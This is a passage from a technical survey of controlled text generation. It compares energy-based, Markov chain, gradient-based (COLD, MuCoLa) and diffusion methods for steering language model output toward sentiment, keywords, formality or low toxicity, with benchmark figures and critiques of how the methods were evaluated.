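| | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 31.9 |
| Only scientists, half women | Science | 1.2 | 100 | 74.7 |
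| | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 28.8 |

(For the first request, the paper's text gives 35.6% instead of 36.7%.)

All the shares moved in the right direction, but the large increases fell well short of their targets. Part of the shortfall may come from fitting the weights, which stopped once the squared error was below 0.01. For a single requirement, that allows the target itself to be off by up to ten percentage points. The rest comes from training. Female scientists were the hardest case. If the two features were independent, only about one in 1,100 of the base model's biographies would have had both.

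Khalifa and colleagues also investigated why the new models do not reach 100% on requirements that apply to every text. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them in the ordinary way. When the model best predicted the held-out texts, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

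Reinforcement learning reached slightly higher scores on 17 such requirements but produced less varied text. When the requirement was very positive text, the method of Ziegler and colleagues produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times in 10,000 samples, and one other sentence 3,560 times. Two sentences would hardly make up most of the target distribution implied by the method's KL penalty, so the collapse very likely came from training rather than from the target.

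The new models scored 56% on positive sentiment and 51% on negative sentiment, compared with 52% and 14% for PPLM, with 500 texts per method. The scores came from the same one-layer classifier that both methods had used for control, so they show which method did better by that classifier's measure, and readers might not notice the same difference.

Training a new model is not a plug-in method, because it changes the weights. A user who wants 60% women instead of 50% has to train again. But the trained model generates text as fast as the base model and needs no scorer.

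### Markov chains and the Metropolis-Hastings rule

Khalifa and colleagues suggested using *Markov chain Monte Carlo* to close the remaining gap. This method starts from any text and changes it in random steps, each depending only on the current text. If the steps have the right probabilities, the share of time the method spends on each text approaches that text's probability under the target distribution.

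The *Metropolis-Hastings rule* supplies those probabilities. From the current text $x$, the program proposes a new text $x'$ with probability $q(x' \mid x)$ and accepts it with probability

$$A = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p^*(x')\;q(x \mid x')}{p^*(x)\;q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

After a rejection, the chain stays at $x$ for another step. The target $p^*$ appears only as a ratio, so $Z$ cancels. Resampling methods such as Deng and colleagues' also need a proposal distribution (Ou, 2022, *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*). But a Markov chain can improve a text in small steps, whereas resampling has to find a good one among complete drafts.

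Suppose the current text is "The service was slow" and the program proposes to replace "slow" with "good". The proposal model gives "good" a probability of 0.20 and "slow" 0.02. The new sentence is more fluent, which lowers its energy by 0.5, and a classifier's probability of positive sentiment rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the target distribution, the new text is therefore $e^{0.5} \times 3 \approx 4.9$ times as probable as the old one. But the proposal model is also ten times as likely to propose "good" as "slow", so the program accepts the change with probability $4.9 \times 0.02/0.20 \approx 0.49$.

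Rejecting about half of these improvements keeps the long-run proportions right. The reverse move, from "good" to "slow", has a ratio above 1, so the program always accepts it, but proposes it only 2% of the time. If "slow" has 1 unit of probability and "good" has the correct 4.9, the flow from "slow" to "good" is $1 \times 0.20 \times 0.49 \approx 0.1$, and the flow back is $4.9 \times 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.1$. The flows cancel, so the proportions stay as the target requires.

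### Mix and Match

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, applied this rule to a weighted sum of black-box scores:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,E_i(x)$$

The fluency term comes from BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. The program hides each token in turn, takes BERT's logit for the original token, and sums the negated logits. A classifier contributes $-\log p(a \mid x)$. For rewriting an existing sentence, a further term counts the changed tokens, and another can measure the change in meaning.

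BERT also makes the proposals. At each step the program hides one token, draws a replacement from BERT's probabilities, and accepts or rejects it by applying the Metropolis-Hastings rule to the total energy. To continue a prompt, it starts with a row of blanks after the prompt and never changes the prompt. The user has to choose the length in advance.

The sampler visits each position 8 to 15 times, so a 20-token text takes 160 to 300 proposals. Each proposal changes the context of every other token, so scoring the text from scratch takes 20 BERT passes per proposal, or 3,200 to 6,000 in total. Mireshghallah and colleagues report 8 seconds per text, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE.

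In the main sentiment test, the program had to reverse the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews. For example, it changed "Good selection of parts and accessories and reasonable prices" to "poor selection of parts and accessories and high prices". The table compares its results with those of two systems trained for such rewriting.

| Rewriting method | External classifier (%) | Steering classifier (%) | Tokens changed | Median perplexity |
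|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 85.6 | 83.7 | 5.8 | 170 |
| Trained autoencoder | 79.8 | 84.9 | 4.2 | 201 |
| Trained translation system | 80.2 | 84.9 | 3.7 | 172 |
| Mix and Match, stronger classifier term | 90.0 | 97.5 | 2.8 | 164 |
| Mix and Match, stronger distance term | 82.9 | 94.7 | 1.8 | 192 |
| Classifier term alone | 84.5 | 99.0 | 8.4 | 3,825 |

The last row is from a test without the fluency and distance terms. A perplexity of 3,825 suggests gibberish, yet the external classifier accepted these texts slightly more often than those produced with the stronger distance term. The external classifier and the one in the energy are both versions of BERT fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, so they may make similar errors.

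The weights in this test were much larger than those in the "slow" example. The classifier term had a weight of 100, so a fall in its probability from 0.90 to 0.85 made a text about 300 times less probable. In the version with the stronger distance term, each changed token added 50 units of energy. Leaving fluency aside, changing one more token lowered the total energy only if it multiplied the classifier's probability by more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, which explains why the program edited so little. With weights this large, the chain behaves more like a search for the best-scoring text than a sampler that visits many texts.

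When the task was to make informal sentences formal, the external classifier classified 19% to 23% of Mix and Match's rewrites as formal, compared with 3% to 8% of the trained systems' rewrites. But it classified only 9.4% of human rewrites as formal, so it is a poor measure of success on this task.

Another experiment shows how narrowly the method can satisfy a score. Mireshghallah and colleagues used it to revise sentences from short stories so that characters had more or less agency, for instance by changing "wish" to "pursue". They measured success with a trained classifier and a list of verbs.

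| Terms in the energy, besides fluency and distance | Success by classifier (%) | Success by verb list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 96.5 | 69.0 |
| Verb list | 23.1 | 86.0 |
| Both | 90.2 | 89.4 |

When the energy included only the verb list, the classifier rejected three quarters of the texts. Whole-text energies make it easy to add a second scorer, and doing so brought both measures to about 90%. The texts might still score poorly on a third measure that was not included in the energy.

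Continuing a prompt was harder for Mix and Match than rewriting a sentence. At 20 tokens, the classifier used for steering detected the requested sentiment in 96.3% of its texts, but the external classifier did so in only 65.9%, compared with 57.6% for PPLM and 50% for guessing. Crowdworkers judged Mix and Match more fluent than PPLM 63% of the time at this length, but only 47% of the time at 50 tokens. Its lead on short texts may be partly because it generates text to a fixed length and finishes its sentences, whereas PPLM's break off, as in "swimming, diving and snorke". Each method scored better under the model it generates with, PPLM on GPT-2 perplexity and Mix and Match on BERT energy.

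For topics, the energy used a count of listed words in the text instead of a trained scorer. Mix and Match's text contained these words slightly less often than FUDGE's (1.21 against 1.45 on the paper's scale, with 0.23 for unsteered GPT-2), but crowdworkers preferred its fluency 63.5% of the time. As with PPLM's word lists, a text could contain listed words without being about the topic. Asked for text about space, Mix and Match wrote of a "performance space" that was "packed with classical music".

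### C3TG: several attributes and a rewriting model

A 2026 method builds a similar energy around a larger language model. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *C3TG*, want to control 17 attributes in any combination, each at a chosen intensity, such as joy at 0.9 and humour at 0.85. They fine-tune a separate copy of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, for each attribute. To write the first draft, the program combines the copies' next-token probabilities $Q_i$ in a weighted geometric mean:

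$$P(v) \propto \prod_i Q_i(v)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i$$

The formula does not include the unmodified Llama 2, so the base model influences the draft only through what the fine-tuned copies have retained of it.

BERT classifiers $C_i$ then score the draft against the requested intensities $T_i$:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,|C_i(x) - T_i| \;+\; \sum_j \beta_j\,|C_j(x) - C_j(x_{\text{prev}})|$$

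The first sum penalises both too much and too little of an attribute. The second is the penalty for conflicts. Each revision targets a few attributes, and this penalty grows if the others move away from their values in the previous draft $x_{\text{prev}}$. For example, making the text funnier should not make it less professional.

Another copy of Llama 2 turns the scores into instructions, such as to strengthen the theme of courage while keeping the meaning, and the language model rewrites the draft. Each round has up to three of these stages. The program stops when the energy falls to 0.025 or less. If it runs out of rounds first, it returns the lowest-energy draft. In the paper's example, "every day presents new opportunities to grow" becomes a sentence about flexing "our courage muscles". All four attributes are marked as achieved, but the energy is still 0.565. The first sum contributes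 0.45 of that, although it should be zero if every score matches its target.

C3TG uses the energy to guide a search. It has no acceptance rule to make the drafts follow a distribution, and adding one would be difficult because the energy of a text depends on the previous draft.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two collections of stories. Five experts also rated the texts from 1 to 5. The table gives results for ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories. Model Arithmetic is a 2024 method that combines the outputs of several language models during generation.

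| Method | Classifier accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Attribute match, human | Fluency, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 32.4 | 15.0 | 3.40 | 2.53 |
| Mix and Match | 49.8 | 22.7 | 3.86 | 3.11 |
| Model Arithmetic | 87.5 | 11.1 | 4.20 | 3.85 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 79.0 | 8.5 | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Prompted language model | 89.5 | 5.4 | 4.73 | 3.97 |
| C3TG | 90.4 | 4.0 | 4.74 | 4.53 |

The most informative comparison is with the prompted model, which came within one point of C3TG on accuracy and within 0.01 on the experts' rating of how well the text matched the requested attributes. C3TG led more clearly in fluency. On the other collection, WritingPrompts, C3TG had a larger lead over prompting in accuracy (85.6% against 80.0%), but the experts rated Model Arithmetic's match higher, at 3.77 against 3.65. Li and colleagues do not name a judging classifier separate from those in the energy.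 If the same classifiers both guided and judged the text, the accuracy figures favour C3TG, because it revises its text until it scores well enough on those classifiers.

On ROCStories, the first draft alone reached an accuracy of 65.2%, so revision accounts for much of the final score. Without the conflict penalty, accuracy was 78.5%. In a test with conflicting requests, fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0, C3TG missed the requested intensities by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for prompting and 0.27 for Model Arithmetic. Attributes that should have stayed the same changed by 0.16, 0.25 and 0.38, respectively. Exact intensities are hard to express in a prompt, so classifier feedback plausibly helps most with requests of this kind. However, the test covered only one conflicting pair and one overlapping pair, romance and love.

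To measure toxicity, the researchers had each method rewrite posts from 4chan's political board and scored the results with an outside service. The average score was 0.12 for C3TG, 0.16 for both the fine-tuned model and Model Arithmetic, and 0.29 for the prompted model.

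## Moving a whole text by gradients: COLD, MuCoLa and diffusion models, from 2021

Mix and Match changes one token at a time, with no indication of which token to try next. If the scorer is a neural network, its gradient indicates which tokens to try at every position at once.

A gradient describes only small changes, though, and text can't change gradually from the word "good" to the word "bad". From 2021, researchers therefore replaced each token with a vector of numbers, moved all the vectors along the gradient, and converted the result back into words.

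### Gradient plus noise

Let $y$ stand for the vectors at all positions together. The basic update is

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\nabla E(y) + \sqrt{2\eta\tau}\;z$$

Subtracting the gradient $\nabla E(y)$ lowers the energy, which makes the text more probable under the target. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the vectors move. The last term adds new noise $z$ at each step, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. This procedure is called *Langevin dynamics*. After many small steps, the vectors follow a distribution proportional to $e^{-E(y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$, this is the target distribution.

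An example with a single number $y$ and energy $y^2/2$ shows what the noise does. Without noise and with $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies $y$ by 0.9, so every run approaches zero, the point of lowest energy. With noise at $\tau = 1$, the runs spread out into a bell curve with a variance of $1/(1-\eta/2) \approx 1.05$, slightly above the target's variance of 1. The excess comes from the step size, and an acceptance test like that of Metropolis-Hastings would remove it.

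Lowering the temperature $\tau$ turns sampling into a search for the text with the lowest energy. If the energy is $-\log p(x)$, a text twice as probable as another under the base model is also twice as likely to be sampled at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.05$, it is about a million ($2^{20}$) times as likely.

### MuCoCO: thresholds instead of weights

In *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021) introduced MuCoCO, which follows the gradient without adding noise. It produces one optimised text for each input, and they tested it on rewriting and translation, where one good output is enough.

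Each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and all tokens start out equally likely. To compute the energy, the program feeds the models the most probable token at each position. It then uses the gradient to adjust the probabilities and repeats this 100 times. The length is fixed in advance, so the program tries 11 lengths close to that of the base model's own output.

Mix and Match adds its scores with fixed weights. MuCoCO searches for the most probable text whose other scores all meet a threshold, such as a probability of at least 0.5 that the text is formal. The two approaches can choose different texts. Suppose three candidates have the following costs, where lower is better.

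| Candidate | Fluency cost, $-\log p(x)$ | Formality cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5.0 |
| B | 26 | 2.5 |
| C | 30 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 3 on formality, B is the best choice. But no fixed weight $w$ on formality gives B the lowest total, because B beats A only if $w$ is above 2.4 and beats C only if $w$ is below 1.67. Kumar and colleagues expect such cases when neural networks compute the scores. They also point out that weights are hard to tune when one score runs from zero to infinity and another from zero to one.

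In early experiments, the program often quickly produced sentences that met the thresholds but were not fluent. Kumar and colleagues therefore start with thresholds so loose that only fluency matters, and tighten them between steps 40 and 80.

One test of MuCoCO used 1,312 informal sentences and a model that rewrites text in a formal style. A classifier rated the unsteered model's output as formal 78% of the time, compared with 85% for FUDGE and 93% for MuCoCO with a formality constraint. Adding two constraints on similarity to the original sentence kept formality at 92% and preserved meaning better than the unsteered model did. The classifier used for rating was separate from the one used for steering, but both were trained on the same collection of formal and informal sentences.

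Translation was harder. Kumar and colleagues selected 1,360 French subtitles whose ordinary English translations all counted as informal. With a constraint on formality alone, MuCoCO made 30% of the translations formal. Adding a constraint on meaning lowered this to 23%. FUDGE made 6% formal. Two annotators compared 100 translations that MuCoCO made under both constraints to ordinary ones, and preferred MuCoCO's 37% of the time and the ordinary ones 18% of the time.

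It took about 90 minutes to process 1,200 sentences, compared with 20 for FUDGE and 2 to 5 for ordinary decoding.

### COLD: sampling with a vector of logits

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) added noise to the gradient updates. COLD stores a logit for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so a position in this "soft" text can be partly one word and partly another. It starts from the logits of the base model's continuation and runs 2,000 Langevin steps.

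The energy is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Its fluency term compares the soft text at each position with the base model's prediction from the soft text before it:

$$f_{\text{fluency}}(y) = \sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})\,\log \text{softmax}(y_t)(v)$$

If the base model gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, this term is highest when the soft text has the same 60–40 split. It therefore doesn't push the soft text toward a single word, and the energy differs from $-\log p(x)$ for a finished text. Another term is higher when the text overlaps more with a list of keywords or a reference text. A third raises the probability of a required continuation, so the end of a story can influence its middle.

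Picking the token with the highest logit at each position often produces text that isn't fluent. COLD instead takes the base model's $k$ most probable next tokens, given the words already chosen, and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft text. It adds any required keywords to the candidates. This *top-k filtering* can override the result of the Langevin steps.

COLD also reduces the noise as it runs. With its step size of 0.1, the noise schedule corresponds to a temperature of 5 at the start and at most 0.05 in the last 500 steps. Qin and colleagues describe this as moving from exploration to optimisation.

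Qin and colleagues did not test sentiment or toxicity. They steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on three other tasks:

- *Filling in the middle of a story.* Crowdworkers rated the coherence of 200 stories from 1 to 5. COLD scored 2.96, compared with 2.87 for DELOREAN, an earlier gradient method, and 2.70 for simply continuing the opening sentence.
- *Changing an ending to fit a new beginning, with as few edits as possible.* On a scale of 1 to 3, COLD scored 2.12 for coherence and 1.82 for keeping the original ending. A plain continuation was more coherent, at 2.30, but scored 1.21 for keeping the ending.
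- *Writing a sentence with given keywords.* COLD included 94.5% of the keywords on average. NeuroLogic, a search method built for this task, included 91.0%, but people rated its text as more fluent (2.53 against 2.07 on a scale of 1 to 3).

Mix and Match did poorly on the story endings because it stayed too close to the original. Qin and colleagues say this is because it changes one token at a time, which makes it hard to move far from the starting text. Mix and Match took 33.5 seconds per text. COLD took 33.6 seconds with GPT-2 XL and 22.7 with a version of GPT-2 about the size of the BERT model in Mix and Match.

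### MuCoLa: moving between real tokens

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so storing a number for each one at every position in a 20-token text means keeping a million numbers in memory. MuCoLa, introduced by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, saves memory by adjusting the tokens' embeddings instead. In GPT-2 Large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, so the same text needs about 26,000. With one classifier as a constraint, MuCoLa could generate 500 tokens on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 20 when using vocabulary-sized vectors.

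MuCoLa works as follows:

1. The program fills every position after the prompt with the embedding of a random token.
2. It takes a Langevin step on all the embeddings.
3. It replaces each resulting vector with the nearest embedding of a real token.
4. It repeats this for up to 250 iterations, and adjusts the strength of each constraint along the way.
5. It returns the most probable text among those that met the constraints and kept recurring. If several attempts fail, it returns an ordinary sample from the base model.

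The third step is called *projection*. Without it, most low-energy results were garbled, because the classifiers gave good scores to vectors that corresponded to no real text.

A constraint might require a toxicity probability below 0.1. Let $f(x)$ be the logarithm of that probability and $\epsilon$ the logarithm of 0.1. The energy and the update of the multiplier $\lambda$ are

$$E(x) = -\log p(x) + \lambda\,(f(x) - \epsilon), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\lambda + \alpha\,(f(x)-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

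The multiplier starts at zero, rises while the text violates the constraint and falls once the text satisfies it. MuCoLa uses $\alpha = 1$ and normally updates $\lambda$ every 20 iterations. It also reduces oscillation with MuCoCO's damping term, which adds the current violation to the multiplier. The table traces a made-up example.

| Update | Toxicity probability | $f(x)-\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Weight with damping |
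|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 3.69 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 4.38 | 5.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 3.69 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 2.08 | 0.47 |

If the probability then stayed at 0.05, three more updates would bring $\lambda$ back to zero. A fixed weight of 4 would keep pushing toxicity down after it fell below 0.1, making the text less fluent, while a weight of 0.5 might never bring it down to 0.1.

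Kumar and colleagues argue that the output is a true sample from the base model, because the energy reduces to $-\log p(x)$ once the multipliers reach zero. This is doubtful, because MuCoLa's noise schedule lowers the temperature from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 iterations and keeps it there, which strongly favours the most probable texts. The way MuCoLa chooses the final output also favours them. Later work proved that samplers of this kind do not sample from their target distribution. A faster alternative, BOLT, followed in 2023.

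MuCoLa also limits which scorers can be plugged in. They must be differentiable, and every classifier has to use the base model's embeddings, so Kumar and colleagues had to fine-tune their classifiers with GPT-2's embeddings built in.

### MuCoLa on toxicity

Kumar and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' toxicity test on GPT-2 Large, with a threshold of 0.01. The steering classifier was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, and Perspective scored the results.

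| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25 | 0.85 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 0.371 | 13 | 0.78 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38 | 0.82 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 30 | 0.82 |

MuCoLa's advantage over DExperts is smaller than it looks. The main DExperts result from Liu and colleagues had a perplexity of 32, close to MuCoLa's. Kumar and colleagues evidently reused the figures for plain GPT-2 and GeDi, which are identical to those Liu and colleagues published a year earlier. Perspective's scores tended to fall over time, so a method scored later could have gained an advantage.

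Human judges saw no clear difference between MuCoLa and DExperts. Kumar and colleagues asked three people to compare each pair of outputs, using two pairs for each of 200 prompts. The judges found MuCoLa's text less toxic in 8.5% of judgements and DExperts' in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. MuCoLa did slightly better at staying on topic (22.5% against 19%), and the two were about equally fluent.

In a test on 100 prompts, tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the toxicity probability from 0.268 to 0.094. Perplexity changed little, from 32 to 29, but diversity fell from 0.85 to 0.82.

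### MuCoLa on sentiment

For positive sentiment, each method generated 20 continuations of each of PPLM's 15 prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained steering classifiers on film reviews (SST-2) and on Yelp reviews. They report results from three external classifiers, but not the texts' scores on the steering classifiers. Two of the external classifiers were trained on the same data as the steering classifiers. The third was trained on 15 datasets and is the most informative. The table gives results for 20-token texts. Another classifier assessed whether the texts were grammatical.

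| Method | Positive, SST-2 judge (%) | Positive, Yelp judge (%) | Positive, broad judge (%) | Perplexity | Grammatical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 | 39 | 78.7 |
| FUDGE | 67.6 | 63.0 | 79.3 | 10 | 94.0 |
| GeDi | 99.0 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 269 | 54.0 |
| DExperts | 91.2 | 83.4 | 95.4 | 55 | 81.6 |
| MuCoLa, SST-2 classifier | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 28 | 80.8 |
| MuCoLa, Yelp classifier | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 32 | 76.0 |
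| MuCoLa, both classifiers | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 29 | 76.7 |

MuCoLa scored clearly below DExperts on the broad judge when it used one classifier. With a second classifier it scored about the same, since the difference of 0.6 points is about two texts in 300. But the two classifiers were trained on both collections of reviews, while the experts in this comparison were trained only on SST-2. A version of MuCoLa with no trained classifier, which used GPT-2 to compare how well the text fitted the words "positive" and "negative", reached 93.0% on the broad judge.

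In a small human comparison with DExperts, people found MuCoLa's text more positive in 23.3% of the 90 judgements and DExperts' text more positive in 16.7%, a difference of six judgements. MuCoLa also stayed on topic more often (26.7% against 13.3%) but was slightly less fluent.

At 50 tokens, MuCoLa started to repeat itself. One continuation of "Once upon a time" was about being "a big fan" of *The Big Lebowski* and used the phrase again at the end. Another listed people who were "the most beautiful", "the most kind" and "the most just". With the SST-2 classifier, perplexity fell to 15, compared with 36 for plain GPT-2, and the share of texts judged grammatical fell to 72.7%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the repetition to the fact that MuCoLa favours high-probability text. (For the version with two classifiers, the sentiment scores and perplexity at 50 tokens are identical to those at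 12, which is probably a copying error.)

### MuCoLa on keywords

Requiring a keyword is a yes-or-no condition, which has no gradient, so MuCoLa measures how far the closest embedding in the text is from the keyword's embedding. It sets the threshold just above the value this measure takes when the keyword is present, so the text passes only if it contains the word.

The test used sets of four or five keywords. On average, MuCoLa included 4.49 of them and COLD 4.24. 99.7% of MuCoLa's texts contained every keyword. Kumar and colleagues list COLD's 94.5% as the same measure, but in Qin and colleagues' paper it is the average share of keywords present. The published figures for NeuroLogic are also inconsistent, since an average of 3.30 words out of at least four is at most 83%, not the reported 91%.

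People rated MuCoLa's fluency at 2.29, between COLD's 2.07 and NeuroLogic's 2.53. MuCoLa had the lowest perplexity of the three, at 23.5, but the program kept the lowest-perplexity text from several attempts. It also used GPT-2 to extend the shorter texts by ordinary generation, which adds predictable words and lowers the average. A sentence can include every required word and still make no sense, as in "The bean pour bowl roast is a machine".

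Constraints can also conflict. When Kumar and colleagues asked for positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time. It was also 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation.

### Diffusion-LM: gradients while the text takes shape

COLD and MuCoLa apply gradients to language models trained to predict the next token. A *diffusion model* is instead trained to turn noise into data. During training, a program adds more and more noise to real examples, and the network learns to undo it. To generate an example, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

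Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, applied this to sequences of word vectors. Let $x_t$ be the vectors with noise level $t$. At each step from $x_t$ to the cleaner $x_{t-1}$, the program makes three gradient updates to increase

$$\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(a \mid x_{t-1})$$

The first term keeps the vectors close to what the diffusion model predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on fluency. The second comes from a classifier trained on noisy vectors, so it can score a text before any of its words are settled. Early steps can settle the overall structure and later ones the individual words. At the end, the program rounds each vector to a word. To improve this rounding, the researchers trained the network to predict the clean vectors at every step. During generation, they can also move each predicted vector to the nearest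 word vector.

Li and colleagues trained Diffusion-LM, a model with 80 million parameters, on 50,000 restaurant descriptions. They tested whether it could produce particular content, such as Japanese food, and several kinds of grammatical structure, but did not test sentiment or toxicity. They measured success with exact matching, a part-of-speech tagger and an off-the-shelf parser rather than the steering classifier. The table compares Diffusion-LM with FUDGE and with GPT-2 models trained separately for each requirement.

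| Requirement | FUDGE (%) | Diffusion-LM (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given content | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Given sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Given sentence structure | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Given type of phrase at a given position | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Given length | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

PPLM, which Li and colleagues tested only on content, scored 9.9%. Diffusion-LM's advantage over FUDGE is largest for requirements that involve the whole sentence. If FUDGE gets one part of speech wrong, its classifier gives every continuation a low score and no longer helps. Diffusion-LM can change any position until generation ends. In one example, it made a phrase one word too long but dropped a conjunction to compensate, so the rest of the sentence still fitted the required structure.

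Diffusion-LM also combined requirements by adding the classifiers' log-probabilities. When asked for both content and sentence structure, it scored 69.8% on content and 74.8% on structure, while FUDGE scored 61.7% and 15.4%, but its text was less fluent than FUDGE's. With steering, it was 1.5 times slower than FUDGE and 60 times faster than PPLM. As a plain language model, it predicted text less well than an ordinary transformer. These results come from short sentences in a narrow domain.

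Diffusion-LM can't use a classifier that someone else trained on ordinary text, because its classifier has to work on noisy vectors. According to the survey *Diffusion Models* (2022), SSD-LM removes this limitation by running the diffusion over the vocabulary itself.

### Learning when to push, 2026

More recent diffusion language models work with tokens directly. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, starts from a row of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens, keeps the ones it is most confident about and repeats. Developers often steer such models by *classifier-free guidance*. The model computes its logits once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

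$$\ell = \ell_{\text{without}} + (1+\gamma)\,(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary prompting. The formula resembles that of DExperts but uses the same model for both terms, so there is no attribute model to train.

Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, used a score to learn how strong the guidance should be at each stage of generation. A small network chose the guidance strength $\gamma$ from 13 values between 0 and 3 at 30 points. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the finished text's sentiment, low perplexity and similarity to the original, and left LLaDA's weights unchanged. They then averaged the network's choices into one schedule per task.

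They tested the schedules on 500 Yelp sentences in each direction, with 60 generation steps. The learned schedule in the table is the plain average.

| Guidance | Positive to negative (%) | Perplexity | Negative to positive (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.0 | 185 | 32.8 | 137 |
| Rising steadily | 98.6 | 346 | 38.0 | 301 |
| Strongest in the middle | 97.6 | 199 | 38.6 | 163 |
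| Learned | 99.4 | 145 | 40.2 | 110 |

Learning the schedule improved fluency more than control. In the harder direction, the learned schedule changed the sentiment of about 37 more sentences than fixed guidance, but only eight more than the schedule strongest in the middle. Nearly 60% of the sentences still failed. With 30 steps, a steadily rising schedule did slightly better than the learned one (41.8% against 40.1%), but its perplexity was three times as high. Zhou and Van de Cruys do not say whether the classifier that judged the results was different from the one in the reward, and they used GPT-2's perplexity in both the reward and the evaluation.

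In the learned schedules, guidance for sentiment started strong and then weakened, while guidance for keywords and length was strongest in the first half. Length control improved the most, from 76.0% to 92.8%. Keyword success rose only from 71.4% to 74.6%.

The sample outputs suggest why results differ so much between the two directions of sentiment change. LLaDA's prompt was to rewrite a negative sentence as a positive one "while preserving the original meaning". Given "never will i be back to this place", both fixed and learned guidance produced "I will never revisit this place." Making a positive sentence negative only required replacing "good" with "bad" or adding "not". LLaDA may be treating "positive" and "negative" partly as grammatical terms, or giving priority to the original meaning. Stronger guidance exaggerates the effect of the whole prompt, including the instruction to preserve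 meaning, which conflicts with changing the sentiment. Rewording the prompt might therefore help more than changing the guidance schedule.

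## Whether the samplers reach their target, and faster replacements, 2022 to 2025

COLD and MuCoLa both use Langevin dynamics, which is guaranteed to reach its target distribution when the energy is smooth and the space is continuous. Text is discrete, and in 2023 researchers showed that the guarantee does not apply to either method. Some of those researchers built samplers that provably reach their target. Others returned to generating text from left to right, looking for a single good text as quickly as possible.

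### How three samplers miss

The target distribution gives probability only to real texts. COLD's Langevin steps follow a density over all possible vectors, most of which don't correspond to any text. Both use the same energy formula, but *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* points out that the two distributions can be completely unrelated. If the energy keeps falling as the vectors grow, the density does not exist, and the vectors drift to infinity.

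MuCoLa returns to real tokens after every step, so it only uses gradients computed there. A gradient gives the slope at one point, which does not determine the energy at another. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) gives an example with two allowed values, −1 and 1, and a log-probability proportional to $\sin(\pi x/2)$. If the constant of proportionality is 2, the value 1 should turn up $e^4 \approx 55$ times as often as −1. But the gradient is zero at both points, so a sampler that relies on gradients alone visits them equally often.

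Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), in *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, had already objected to COLD's continuous vectors and MuCoLa's projection, and proposed a fix. They divide the embedding space into *Voronoi cells*, one per token, each containing the points closest to that token's embedding. They spread each token's probability over its cell, so the energy jumps at the borders. The sampler gives the current vectors a random push and lets them move like a particle. Suppose the particle reaches a border with momentum $m$ toward it, and the energy there rises by $\Delta$. If $m^2 > 2\Delta$, the particle crosses and its momentum drops to $\sqrt{m^2 - 2\Delta}$. Otherwise it bounces back. Moving to a token a third as probable raises the energy by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so a particle with momentum 2 crosses and its momentum drops to 1.34, while one with momentum 1 bounces back.

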